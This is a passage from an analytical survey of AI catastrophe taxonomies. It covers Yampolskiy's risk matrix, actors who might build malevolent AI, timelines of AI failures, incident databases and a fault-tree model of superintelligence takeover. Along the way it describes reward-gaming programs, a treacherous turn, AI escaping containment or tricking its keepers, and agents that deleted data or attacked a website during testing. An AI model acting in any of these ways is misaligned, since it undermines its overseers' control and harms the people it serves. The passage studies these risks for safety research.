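Slattery and colleagues ran into this problem when they turned the matrix into a coding scheme. At first they treated everything in the "independently" column as unintentional, which fits Watson but not the treacherous turn. They later recorded who caused a risk separately from whether the harm was intended. Of the risks in which an AI pursues its own goals against human ones, they then classed 51 percent as intentional acts by an AI and only 6 percent as unintentional ones. They also found that they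 had used "environment" only to show that nobody had acted. The first version had no clear place for aliens, which one of their sources mentioned and which are neither human nor AI.

The label "independently" can also hide human responsibility, because someone has to build a seed AI and allow it to improve itself. Yampolskiy treated the failure to make an AI stable during self-improvement as a design mistake in cell c, so the same disaster could go in c or g. The choice affects who might prevent the next one, because placing the disaster in g attributes it to the machine alone rather than to the engineers.

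For one example in cell c, Yampolskiy imagined the Islamic State building an AI to enforce Sharia law and the West building one to enforce liberal democracy. Neither case involves a mistake, since each AI might work exactly as its makers intended and still seem malevolent to the other side. Opponents could reasonably put such an AI in cell a, as deliberate harm, while its makers would deny that it belonged in the matrix, so the classification depends on whose idea of harm one uses.

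The matrix has no cell for technological unemployment, although Yampolskiy called it a mild danger in his taxonomy. A company that replaces its staff with reliable software has usually not sabotaged anything or made an engineering error, and the software has not changed itself. The structural category that Zwetsloot and Dafoe added in 2019 fits better, since unemployment can result from many employers responding to the same incentives.

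### Two cases sorted by hand

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on 23 March 2016 and took it offline 16 hours later, after it had become abusive in conversations on Twitter. Suppose two people have to place Tay in the matrix. The first might choose cell b, reasoning that users deliberately taught it to be abusive. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) lends some support to this reading by mentioning Tay in a section on deliberately unethical AI and the abuse of AI systems.

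The second might choose cell h, because the most similar example in the matrix is Watson, which also learned from bad data. Cell c is possible too. Otjacques used it for AI that learns from human behaviour without moral safeguards, since leaving them out is a design mistake. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker did not assign Tay to a cell, but they included it in a list of failures that excluded hacking and other intentional causes, which seems to rule out cell b.

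These readers could agree about everything that happened and still differ over whether the users' behaviour, the missing safeguards or the machine's own learning matters most. Their answers also lead to different remedies. Someone who chooses cell b might ban the users, and someone who chooses cell c would have the engineers add a filter, but cell h, taken literally, suggests neither remedy.

The other case is a flipped sign. It seems to belong in b if a hacker caused it, f if a cosmic ray did, and c if a programmer made a mistake, as really happened in 2019. People who agree that a cosmic ray was responsible could still disagree about the cell. Some would choose f, while others would choose c because a careful designer would not let so much depend on a single bit. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, imagined this accident and attributed it partly to "poor design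 permitting single-bit errors to have vast results".

Yudkowsky wanted a design that would prevent the worst consequences of an error that flips the sign of an AI's goal. Let *V* measure how good an outcome is by human values. An AI built to maximise *V* would, after a sign flip, maximise −*V* and seek the outcome people would hate most, possibly one worse than death. He considered adding a second quantity, *W*, that assigns an enormous penalty to something otherwise harmless, such as pieces of paper with a certain code on them. The AI would normally maximise *V* + *W* and avoid making the papers. After a sign flip, it would maximise −*V* − *W* and fill the universe with them. This would still be a catastrophe, but it would avoid the outcome people would hate most.

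He rejected the idea because the AI might recognise that *W* was only a decoy and remove it from its successors. He preferred to keep a complete description of human values out of early AIs. If the sign were then reversed, the AI would not aim for anything worse than death, because it would have no description of such an outcome.

This remedy does not depend on who or what flipped the sign, so it does not matter here whether the case belongs in b, c or f. Other precautions do depend on the cause. Restricting access helps against hackers, error-correcting memory helps against cosmic rays, and a second programmer who reads the code may catch a mistake.

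## Who might build harmful AI on purpose?

Yampolskiy's claim that deliberate harm is the most important problem in AI safety raises the question of who would attempt it. Pistono and Yampolskiy addressed this question in 2016, two years before a better-known report on malicious uses of AI. Researchers had already published hundreds of papers on how to build a safe machine, but Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of none on how someone might build a malevolent one. They mostly used "malevolent AI" to mean AI designed to do harm, but sometimes included AI that became dangerous by accident.

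### Should anyone publish on malevolent AI?

They modelled their work on computer security, where researchers publish attacks as well as defences. A company cannot repair a weakness it doesn't know about, and a criminal may find it first. In his article for general readers, Yampolskiy compared the work to medical research, in which people study how diseases arise and spread to fight them.

Publishing research on malevolent AI can also help people who want to build it. A good guide to building such a system would be an information hazard of the kind Bostrom catalogued in 2011. Pistono and Yampolskiy therefore said they would withhold any detail that was useful to an attacker, not obvious, and not quickly fixable. They also asked other researchers to publish solutions before releasing code that demonstrates a problem.

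Under this rule, they could still publish a detail they thought obvious but that a criminal might not know. The comparison with computer security is also weaker for advanced AI, because a software company can often release a patch within days, but nobody has a comparable fix for a hostile superintelligence. The paper probably revealed little, though, because many of its technical points just reversed published safety advice.

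Other writers have made similar choices about what to leave out. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* omits some dangers of narrow AI that might give terrorists ideas. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of the AI company's Claude models, lists technical traces that help defenders recognise a hacker, but in biology cases it withholds research techniques and the names of institutions, partly to protect the scientists involved. This difference fits the 2016 rule fairly well, since a defender can block a web address the same day but can't quickly make people immune to a new virus.

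### Eleven kinds of actor

Pistono and Yampolskiy described eleven kinds of actor in a line each and called the list far from comprehensive. They expected these actors to differ in goals, resources and competence, but did not sort them. All eleven fit under four motives, and the table gives rough guesses of their resources.

| Motive | Actors | Likely resources |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Militaries; governments; corporations seeking a monopoly by illegal means; villains who want to take over the world | Large, except perhaps for the villains |
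| Gain from crime | Malicious hackers; criminals who want AI to bear the risk and responsibility | Small to moderate |
| Death or fame | Doomsday cults; depressed people who want an AI to kill them; psychopaths who want a place in history | Usually small |
| Professional interest | People who deny AI risk; unethical safety researchers who want funding | Expert knowledge, sometimes a laboratory |

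The actors with the most destructive aims tend to have the fewest resources. A state can pay for a large AI project, but it has territory and a population to lose. A doomsday cult, which may not care about such losses, would struggle to hire the engineers. Such a group's lack of resources offers less protection as powerful AI becomes cheaper.

Several of these actors don't want to harm the world. Someone who denies AI risk might skip precautions to prove a point, and any disaster that followed would be an accident. An unethical safety researcher could attract a grant with an AI that is alarming but far from catastrophic. A depressed person may want to die without wanting anyone else to. Yampolskiy's popular article left out depressed people and villains, which reduced the list to nine.

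More seriously, the list contains no probabilities, so a government cannot tell whether to worry more about cults or about its own army. Such estimates are hard to find. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scored scenarios from 1 to 10 on their likelihood and on their chance of ending in existential catastrophe, but admitted that the scores rested on intuition. Martin drew on a 2019 survey in which researchers' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7. Martin considered war the biggest threat, which suggests that militaries and governments deserve more attention than the stranger entries on the list.

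### Secrecy and oversight

Pistono and Yampolskiy identified the absence of an oversight board as one of two conditions that would help a malicious project. The board would be a group of AI experts reviewing research proposals and deciding which might lead to AGI. They thought it was very unlikely to stop an uncontrolled AGI but would at least slow its creation. The board would have to be global, because a project could otherwise move to a country that had refused to take part. It would also need to distinguish ordinary AI work from work that leads to AGI, and general-purpose language models have made this harder.

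The other condition was closed source code, which outsiders cannot inspect. A malicious group could hide its work behind patents, trade secrets or appeals to national security. Pistono and Yampolskiy even called closed software and hardware unethical, though they thought a worldwide ban extremely unlikely.

They also had doubts about open code. If anyone could download a safe AI, people without the skill to build one might still be able to make it malevolent. They countered that more people have historically worked to fix software than to damage it, but they left the problem unsolved.

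The argument about fixing software is weaker for AI than for most programs. When volunteers fix a bug in an open-source program, its users want the fixed version and install it, but somebody who wants a harmful AI will keep the unfixed copy.

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can also watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. Anthropic banned a user who was designing a national surveillance platform with Claude's help, but the finished platform ran on a local model, so the ban had no effect on it. Closed models also make it harder for outsiders to check the developer.

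### Error and terror

Pistono and Yampolskiy's list mixes malice with carelessness. Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016) separates them. It looks at agential risks, which come from whoever might use a dangerous technology, and divides them into "terror", in which the agent intends the catastrophe, and "error", in which the agent causes it by accident. An earlier article by Torres, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, credits this distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees. The term "agential s-risk" has a different meaning, the risk that an agent deliberately causes suffering on an astronomical scale.

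Torres argued that researchers had studied weapons and neglected the people who might use them. A warlike world with one weapon that could destroy it is more likely to destroy itself than a peaceful world with many such weapons, but someone who counts only weapons would think the peaceful world more dangerous.

Few agents would want to cause human extinction, because they would have to want everyone else to die and accept their own deaths. Most states and political terrorists would not, since their goals require people to survive. Torres named five types of agent that might still cause an existential catastrophe on purpose: superintelligent machines, people with private grudges, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Torres included rogue states mainly because a permanent world dictatorship would also count as an existential catastrophe. Torres knew of no notable group that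 had tried to kill everyone including itself, but thought one could emerge.

Accidents need no such motive. In Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, the example is a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have a button that would destroy civilisation. If each has a 1 percent chance of pressing it by accident in a decade, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

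or about 99 percent. The calculation assumes that the accidents are independent, and the result depends heavily on the 1 percent, which Torres made up for illustration. At 0.01 percent each, the total falls to about 5 percent. Whether error is a greater threat than terror also depends on how many of the 500 would press the button deliberately, since one determined person would be enough.

Whether harm is deliberate or accidental affects the remedy. Torres discussed using drugs or genetic engineering to make people more empathetic, which might reduce terror, but saw no sign that morally better people make fewer mistakes.

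Turchin and Denkenberger added people who "rationally" accept a small chance of a disaster that would endanger everyone in exchange for private gain. Their examples are a scientist who runs a dangerous experiment in the hope of fame, and the owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety. They put "rationally" in quotation marks because such people ignore how many others are taking the same risk. If 100 projects each carry an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10 percent.

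This category helps answer the objection that the most capable developers want safe products. Companies usually do, since they would lose customers they harmed, so a leading company is unlikely to build a malevolent AI on purpose. But a company can want a safe product and still release it too early. The objection also doesn't apply to militaries, which want some of their products to be dangerous.

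Luke Kemp, a writer on global catastrophe, focused less on malicious individuals. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, quotes Kemp as tracing the danger from nuclear weapons, climate change and new technologies to "secretive, unchecked, power". This resembles Pistono and Yampolskiy's worry about closed code and missing oversight, and it applies to respectable companies and governments as much as to cults. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, proposed combining Kemp's approach with the study of agents who want to destroy the world.

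### Who has misused AI so far?

Pistono and Yampolskiy welcomed the founding of OpenAI, then a new non-profit, and hoped it would help monitor and prevent attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish reports on people who misuse their models. These reports describe governments and criminals far more often than people who want to end the world.

Anthropic says that between December 2025 and August 2026 it caught suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware vendors, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. A Chinese company ran dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026)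 describes romance scams and covert influence campaigns, and its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States.

Most of these people used an ordinary AI rather than building a malevolent one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models. Yampolskiy's matrix classifies this as deliberate harm after deployment.

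The clearest exception is a small team in Russia that tried to build a swarm of attack drones. The onboard AI could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. This is very close to the robot soldiers on the 2016 list, but Anthropic judged that the builders were probably freelancers, and it could not confirm their claims of state funding.

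Corporations may also create risks without the sinister motives that Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI laboratories, which are its competitors, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. Their apparent aim was a better product, not a harmful one, but Anthropic warns that a model copied this way does not inherit Claude's safeguards.

Resources matter less for hacking than they did in 2016. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separated low-risk from high-risk actors, but how well they organised the AI's work did. In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers increasingly using teams of autonomous AI agents. Resources still matter for physical weapons. The weapons developers whom Anthropic caught already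 had expertise and hardware, and a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software still seems to have failed when it test-fired a rocket.

Anthropic's summary of the actors it caught includes no doomsday cults, people seeking suicide by AI, psychopaths seeking fame, people who deny AI risk or unethical safety researchers. Their absence is weak evidence that they are harmless, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, and a company cannot see what people do with models on their own computers. A safety researcher who built a dangerous AI to win a grant would probably do so inside a laboratory, where a search for suspicious customers would not find it.

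Motives are also hard to establish. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, but does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The same work might lead to a vaccine, and Anthropic warns that skilled actors use this ambiguity to hide their intentions. The scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of people who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that their research was basic or defensive.

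## What do failures of narrow AI show about general AI?

Yampolskiy based his case about malevolent AI on what people might want to do, but in 2016 he also argued from accidents that had already happened. He and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of 16 AI failures dating from 1959 to 2016 and used it to predict how future AI would fail. They treated every system on the timeline as narrow AI, but their most serious prediction was about AGI.

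### Sixteen failures

The timeline covers only what its compilers considered failures of the intelligence itself. They left out hacking, other deliberate harm, and failures that they traced to other causes. They also listed only the first case of each kind. Yampolskiy's contacts on Facebook and Twitter supplied examples. Six of the entries are:

- **1959:** The General Problem Solver, an early AI program, failed to solve real-world problems.
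- **1982:** A program for making discoveries discovered how to cheat.
- **1983:** An early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack.
- **2011:** A digital assistant, told to "call me an ambulance", began to address its user as Ambulance.
- **2015:** A robot for grabbing car parts grabbed and killed a man.
- **2016:** A Go program of world-champion standard lost a game.

The last two have nothing obvious in common. The robot also fits the selection rules poorly, because Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that deadly accidents with industrial robots do not result directly from the machines' intelligence.

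They saw an exponential trend in the timeline. Ten of the 16 failures date from 2015 or 2016, but people who suggest examples may remember recent ones best. The list also leaves out repeats, so it shows how often somebody noticed a new way of failing rather than how often AI fails.

Yampolskiy later extended the timeline in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes it as a list of several dozen failures that grow exponentially in frequency and severity. Yampolskiy gave a shorter version, with 20 entries, in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020). One addition was a medical system from 2015 that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The latest entry was still from 2016, more likely because he had not updated the list than because about four years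 had passed without a new kind of failure.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalised from their list that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They expected, for example, that joke-writing software would sometimes not be funny, that software for screening job applicants would be biased, and that a robot exploring Mars would fall into a crater. They also forecast that both AI failures and deliberate harm by malevolent AI would become more frequent and severe in proportion to AI's capability.

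### The inference to general AI

Their argument about AGI runs roughly as follows:

1. Any AI built for a task will eventually fail at it.
2. An AGI could do everything that narrow AIs do, so it would fail in all the ways they fail, and in new ways too.
3. Failures become more frequent and more severe as AI becomes more capable.
4. A single failure of a superintelligence could be a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

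They conclude that we can never assume a fully autonomous machine is safe, and that the best we can achieve is a system that is probably safe.

Premise 1 is almost certainly true, but mainly because it sets no time limit. If a system has some fixed chance of failing each time someone uses it, it will eventually fail. That applies both to a translation program that gets every second sentence wrong and to a far more useful one that gets one in a million wrong. It is also hard to imagine an observation that would refute the premise. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker advise anyone whose security system has not failed yet to "just wait longer".

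The word "failure" is also flexible. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that under the broadest definition of AI, every software bug would count as an AI failure. They even include Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre, on the grounds that many Western observers would consider its effects harmful, although the software does what it was designed to do.

Premise 2 treats failures as if they were abilities. An AGI would, more or less by definition, be able to do everything that narrow systems can do, but it doesn't follow that it would fail in all the ways they fail. The assistant of 2011 made its mistake because it did not understand the sentence, so there is no reason to expect the same mistake from a machine that understands language as well as people do.

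The other half of the premise, that more general systems would fail in new ways, has held up better. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a review of new entries in the AI Incident Database, describes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a task in the company's test environment, and another agent that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while organising a desktop. A chatbot that could only write text would not have been able to do either. These agents combined several abilities with access to someone's data, which is close to what Yampolskiy and Spellchecker meant when they predicted that AGI would combine the failures of narrow systems.

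### More failures or more reports?

Premise 3 is the forecast, and a rising number of reported failures seems to confirm it. But more capable AI also attracts more users and more journalists. The number of reports *R* is

*R* = *N* × *f* × *r*

where *N* is the number of times people use AI, *f* is the share of uses that end in a harmful failure, and *r* is the share of those failures that anyone reports.

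Suppose people use AI a million times in one year, 100 of those uses fail, and the press reports a tenth of the failures, which makes 10 reports. Some years later, people use it 20 million times, only 50 uses per million fail, and the press reports a fifth of the 1,000 failures, which makes 200 reports. Reports have risen twentyfold, although each use is half as likely to fail as before.

The lower failure rate would be little comfort to the people harmed, since there are ten times as many failures. The example fits a forecast about the number of failures but contradicts one about the failure rate. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker did not specify which they meant.

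Greater capability does not have to bring a higher rate of failure. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, notes that deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes much of the decline to the industry's practice of recording and analysing its accidents. The timeline doesn't show whether AI developers will learn from their failures as well as airlines did.

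The forecast about severity has a different problem. The false nuclear warning of 1983 was potentially the worst failure on the timeline, and it came from one of the least capable systems. That system was dangerous because of the decisions that depended on it, and a much more intelligent program that only played Go would have been harmless.

### Incompetence and wrong goals

Premise 1 covers failures of any kind, but premise 4 concerns only failures that end in catastrophe. A superintelligence that told a bad joke would have failed at a task without hurting anyone. To reach their conclusion, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker need evidence that an AGI would fail catastrophically, and most of the timeline doesn't provide it.

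Most of its entries are failures of incompetence. The system was not good enough at its job, and a better one might have managed. In Bostrom's malignant failures the goal is wrong, so greater competence makes them worse. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, draw a similar line between failures of robustness, in which unusual inputs make a system malfunction, and failures of specification, in which it pursues something subtly different from what its designer intended. (They have a third category for systems that people cannot adequately monitor or control.)

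Yampolskiy and Spellchecker knew of cases in which the goal was at fault, but they discussed most of them outside the timeline. One program learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its target. Another paused a game to avoid losing, and another kept touching a football to collect credit for possession. The clearest case on the timeline is a 1982 program that learned to cheat. All of these programs did well by the measure their designers had chosen, and a more capable program might have found the same loopholes sooner. These cases are therefore much better evidence about AGI than the ambulance mistake, though a loophole in a game is very different from one that would kill people.

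Some recent failures also require considerable skill, and can't be explained by an inability to understand a simple sentence. For example, the AI Incident Database has an entry on AI agents that attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, in October 2026, while another company was testing the agents for safety.

Bostrom warned against the opposite inference, from a good record to safety. In *Superintelligence* he imagined a period in which self-driving vehicles and military drones have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, until people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. An AI planning a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well while weak and turns against people once it is strong, would fit this pattern. His argument is also a problem for Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, because if weak systems are a poor guide to strong ones, their failures are no more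 reliable as evidence than their successes.

### What designers overlook

The timeline is more persuasive as evidence about designers. The engineers who built the 2015 image-tagging software presumably did not expect it to label Black people as gorillas, and Microsoft did not expect Tay to become abusive within a day. McGregor observes that even well-intentioned developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once a system is in use. Arnold and Toner argue that even the most rigorous testing cannot reveal every way in which AI might misinterpret its instructions, and that even the rarest malfunctions will occur if a system is used widely enough.

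This argument assumes only that the designers of an AGI would be as fallible as earlier designers, not that an AGI would repeat any earlier failure. They would also be building something harder to understand. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker feared that people would not get a second attempt at building a superintelligence. They also pointed out that software companies find many faults by giving unfinished versions to experienced users, which would be a bad way to test a superintelligence.

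This is a good reason for an AGI project not to assume its designers have thought of everything. It doesn't show that whatever they miss would be catastrophic, or that they couldn't have foreseen it. Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. They class Tay as accidental and a car-factory robot that grabbed and killed a worker as negligent, though they concede that such judgements are partly subjective. Still, if carelessness caused many past failures, more care should prevent some future ones.

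### The AI Incident Database

McGregor launched the AI Incident Database in 2020 to give developers a shared record of failures, like the one airlines have. It defines an incident as a situation in which AI caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. McGregor credits Yampolskiy with incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content. The 2016 timeline already included a similar complaint about the same app. Unlike the timeline, the database includes repeats and deliberate misuse. Its *List of taxonomies* includes the Causal Taxonomy, a descendant of Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix.

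The yearly total of incidents stayed below 100 until 2022. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), gives 233 for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before. The institute's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 for 2025, a further rise of 55 percent. Editors continue to add older cases, so these totals change.

The database has kept growing in 2026. Atherton, its lead editor, counted 108 additions between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 in the three after that. By mid-November the incident numbers had reached 1828, 210 higher than at the end of the July batch.

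Many of these additions describe events from earlier years, and Atherton warns against reading them as a measure of how often harm occurs. More than a dozen of the entries from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton had searched the local media there for cases that the international press had missed. Ranking countries by that batch would make Kosovo appear to have an exceptional problem with AI. The total also depends heavily on Atherton, whom the AI Incident Database credits with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor.

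The OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries, counts incidents differently, using a monitor that collects cases automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That might mean AI is becoming safer, or only that journalists are writing more about other aspects of it.

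*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, also reports that incidents are falling relative to AI use. But it notes that the press may lose interest in failures as AI becomes routine, in which case part of the decline is only a drop in reporting.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters that a harm must pass before it becomes an entry in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and keep a record of it. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. If each filter passed half of the cases that reached it, only 1 in 64 would become an entry.

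Some kinds of cases are also missing more often than others. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking individual is more likely to be recorded than harm spread across a whole society, so incident counts probably understate structural risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that large English-speaking AI companies are overrepresented. Successes are largely absent too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes this gap in its own collection of failures by AI agents, since people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

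Some entries are also not failures in the sense of the 2016 timeline. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026, Atherton grouped 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence. In most of these cases, the AI probably did what its users wanted. They fit the forecast that deliberate harm would increase, but they are not evidence that AI fails more often at its tasks.

Individual entries can be useful even if the totals mislead, because one well-documented case shows that a failure is possible. McGregor gives the example of an engineer working on a self-driving car who reads about an automated system that publicly shamed a Chinese woman for jaywalking after it detected her picture on the side of a bus. The engineer would then know to test the car with pictures of people.

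Estimating a rate requires a figure for *N*, the amount of use, and mandatory reporting of incidents. California records the miles that self-driving cars drive in tests and requires companies to report collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check what could be learned from 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. It found that statistical models of the incident reports were inadequate on their own, and recommended that experts use the models to judge broadly whether a type of harm is rare, spreading or under control. Even this would not work for the catastrophe that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker feared, because there are no past cases to count and the first might kill everyone who could record it.

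## How can many routes to catastrophe be mapped together?

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants also have few past disasters to count. They use fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of smaller events would cause a disaster. Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for superintelligence. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, instead began listing routes to catastrophe that might each be enough alone.

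Both started from the standard story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Sotala was answering critics who said that every step of such a story has to happen before there is a disaster, so a story with more steps is less likely as a whole.

### AND gates and OR gates

A fault tree has the disaster at the top and its possible causes below, with logic gates between the levels. An event above an AND gate happens only if every event directly below the gate happens. A fire, for instance, needs both fuel and heat. An event above an OR gate needs only one of the events directly below it. For example, either a dropped match or a faulty wire could supply the heat.

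If the events are independent and have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ*, the event above an AND gate has the probability

*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*

and the event above an OR gate has the probability

1 − (1 − *p₁*) × (1 − *p₂*) × … × (1 − *pₙ*)

The second formula works out the chance that none of the events happens and subtracts it from 1. If two events each have a 50 percent chance, an AND gate gives 25 percent and an OR gate gives 75 percent.

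### From the catastrophe down to its causes

At the top of Barrett and Baum's tree is a major global catastrophe. It happens if a self-improving AI gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and then acts unsafely. Each half has three conditions, so six things must all be true:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. People create a "seed" AI that can improve itself that far.
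3. Containment fails to stop the AI from gaining its advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Researchers disagree about several of these conditions. Some doubt that people could build an AI of human-level intelligence, let alone one that designs better AIs. Others have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative without any help from its designers, which would make condition 5 false. Bostrom argued that nothing could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, which would make condition 6 true. If any condition is false, the catastrophe in the model does not happen.

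An OR gate sits below condition 2, since there are several ways to build a seed AI. It might have a new design, such as an AGI or a program that is below human level in most respects but excellent at AI research, or it might be an emulation of a human brain. Emulation has its own AND gate, because someone has to scan a brain, translate the scan into digital form and run the simulation.

Condition 3 is less clear. Containment can mean limits that keep an AI from taking off, or barriers around one that is already superintelligent. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits fail "or" the barriers fail. In the next sentence they say that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off "and" nothing contains it. The second version makes more sense, because barriers that hold would make up for limits that failed. If the limits and the barriers each have an independent 50 percent chance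 of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75 percent with "or" and 25 percent with "and".

For condition 4, they consider three approaches to making goals safe. Designers could seek a mathematical proof before launch, train the AI during takeoff somewhat as parents raise a child, or try something else. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation contains a mistake, an adversary interferes, or something unforeseen goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, so this branch has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom.

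The failures of theory and implementation resemble Yudkowsky's philosophical and technical failures. Deliberate harm, which Yampolskiy considered the most important problem in AI safety, is much less prominent. A saboteur counts as an adversary, but a builder who wants a dangerous AI is classified as making no attempt at safe goals, just like a builder who never thought about safety.

Barrett and Baum also did not know how precautions combine, so they labelled two gates "AND/OR?". One joins four precautions that designers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI changes, openness to later training, and other measures. If any one precaution is enough to keep the AI safe, it becomes unsafe only when all four fail. If all four are needed, it becomes unsafe when any one fails. If each precaution has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that the AI is unsafe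 is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, under the first assumption and 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, under the second. Barrett and Baum suggest that a modeller could assign a probability to each version of the gate. Equal weights would give 50 percent here, far from the answer under either assumption.

### Five interventions

Barrett and Baum added five interventions to the tree, drawing heavily on Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. The survey sorted remedies by type, and the tree shows which failure each intervention might prevent.

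| Intervention | What it could affect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that review risky research | Whether anyone builds a seed AI, or a superintelligence without containment | Secret or foreign projects may avoid review |
| Encouraging safety research | Whether the AI's goals are safe | People must know which research actually reduces the risk |
| Enhancing human abilities | Whether people can keep up with a soft takeoff | The technology may come too late, and enhanced people might build unsafe AI |
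| Confinement built into the AI | Whether a superintelligence escapes | The AI may trick or persuade its keepers |
| Enforcement by other AIs | Whether a superintelligence escapes | The enforcing AIs must be willing and able to stop it |

Enhanced abilities would not help in a hard takeoff, which would be too fast even for enhanced people. An intervention's effect can also vary within a branch. A review board might easily notice a large project to imitate parts of the brain but miss an AI that emerged from networks people already used.

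### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that superintelligence through self-improvement is possible. If it is, people have a 50 percent chance of building a seed AI with a new design. They might also emulate a brain, which requires a successful scan (50 percent), translation (50 percent) and simulation (40 percent). The chance of a working emulation is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1

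Either kind of seed AI is enough, so the chance of getting at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.55

Let containment and the attempts at safe goals each have a 50 percent chance of failing. Let there be a 90 percent chance that the AI does not correct its own goals, and assume with Bostrom that nothing can deter it. The chance of catastrophe is then

0.8 × 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.099

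or about 10 percent. Preventing brain emulation altogether would reduce this only to 9 percent, because the other way of building a seed AI would remain. Halving the chance that containment fails would halve the total to about 5 percent. A remedy therefore tends to achieve more if it works against a condition that every route shares.

The calculation assumes that containment and safe goals fail independently. In practice, a developer who is careless about one would probably be careless about the other. Suppose half of all developers are careful and fail at each task 10 percent of the time, while the other half are careless and fail at each 90 percent of the time. Each failure still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of both together is

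0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41

instead of 0.25. The chance of catastrophe rises from 10 to 16 percent.

Under an OR gate, where either failure alone could cause a catastrophe, the same correlation makes a catastrophe less likely. The chance of at least one failure would be 75 percent if the failures were independent but only 59 percent with these developers, because the failures would mostly happen in the same projects.

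Timing could make the two failures less likely to coincide. Barrett and Baum note that an early seed AI might take off more slowly and be easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out safe goals. Containment would then be less likely to fail when unsafe goals were more likely, so multiplying the overall probabilities of the two failures could overstate the danger.

Barrett and Baum left all the probabilities open because they considered many of them highly uncertain and thought estimating them properly would take much more research. In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), they explained how others might estimate them. They proposed that AI experts decide which steps belong in a model and that experts in technological forecasting estimate the time and resources each step requires. Where possible, a model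 should include intermediate steps that people can check against events.

They also warned against combining experts' estimates automatically. If one expert puts a probability at 10 percent and another at 80 percent, the equally weighted average is 45 percent, which neither believes. The experts may disagree because they make different basic assumptions, and the average hides this.

### Catastrophe without superintelligence

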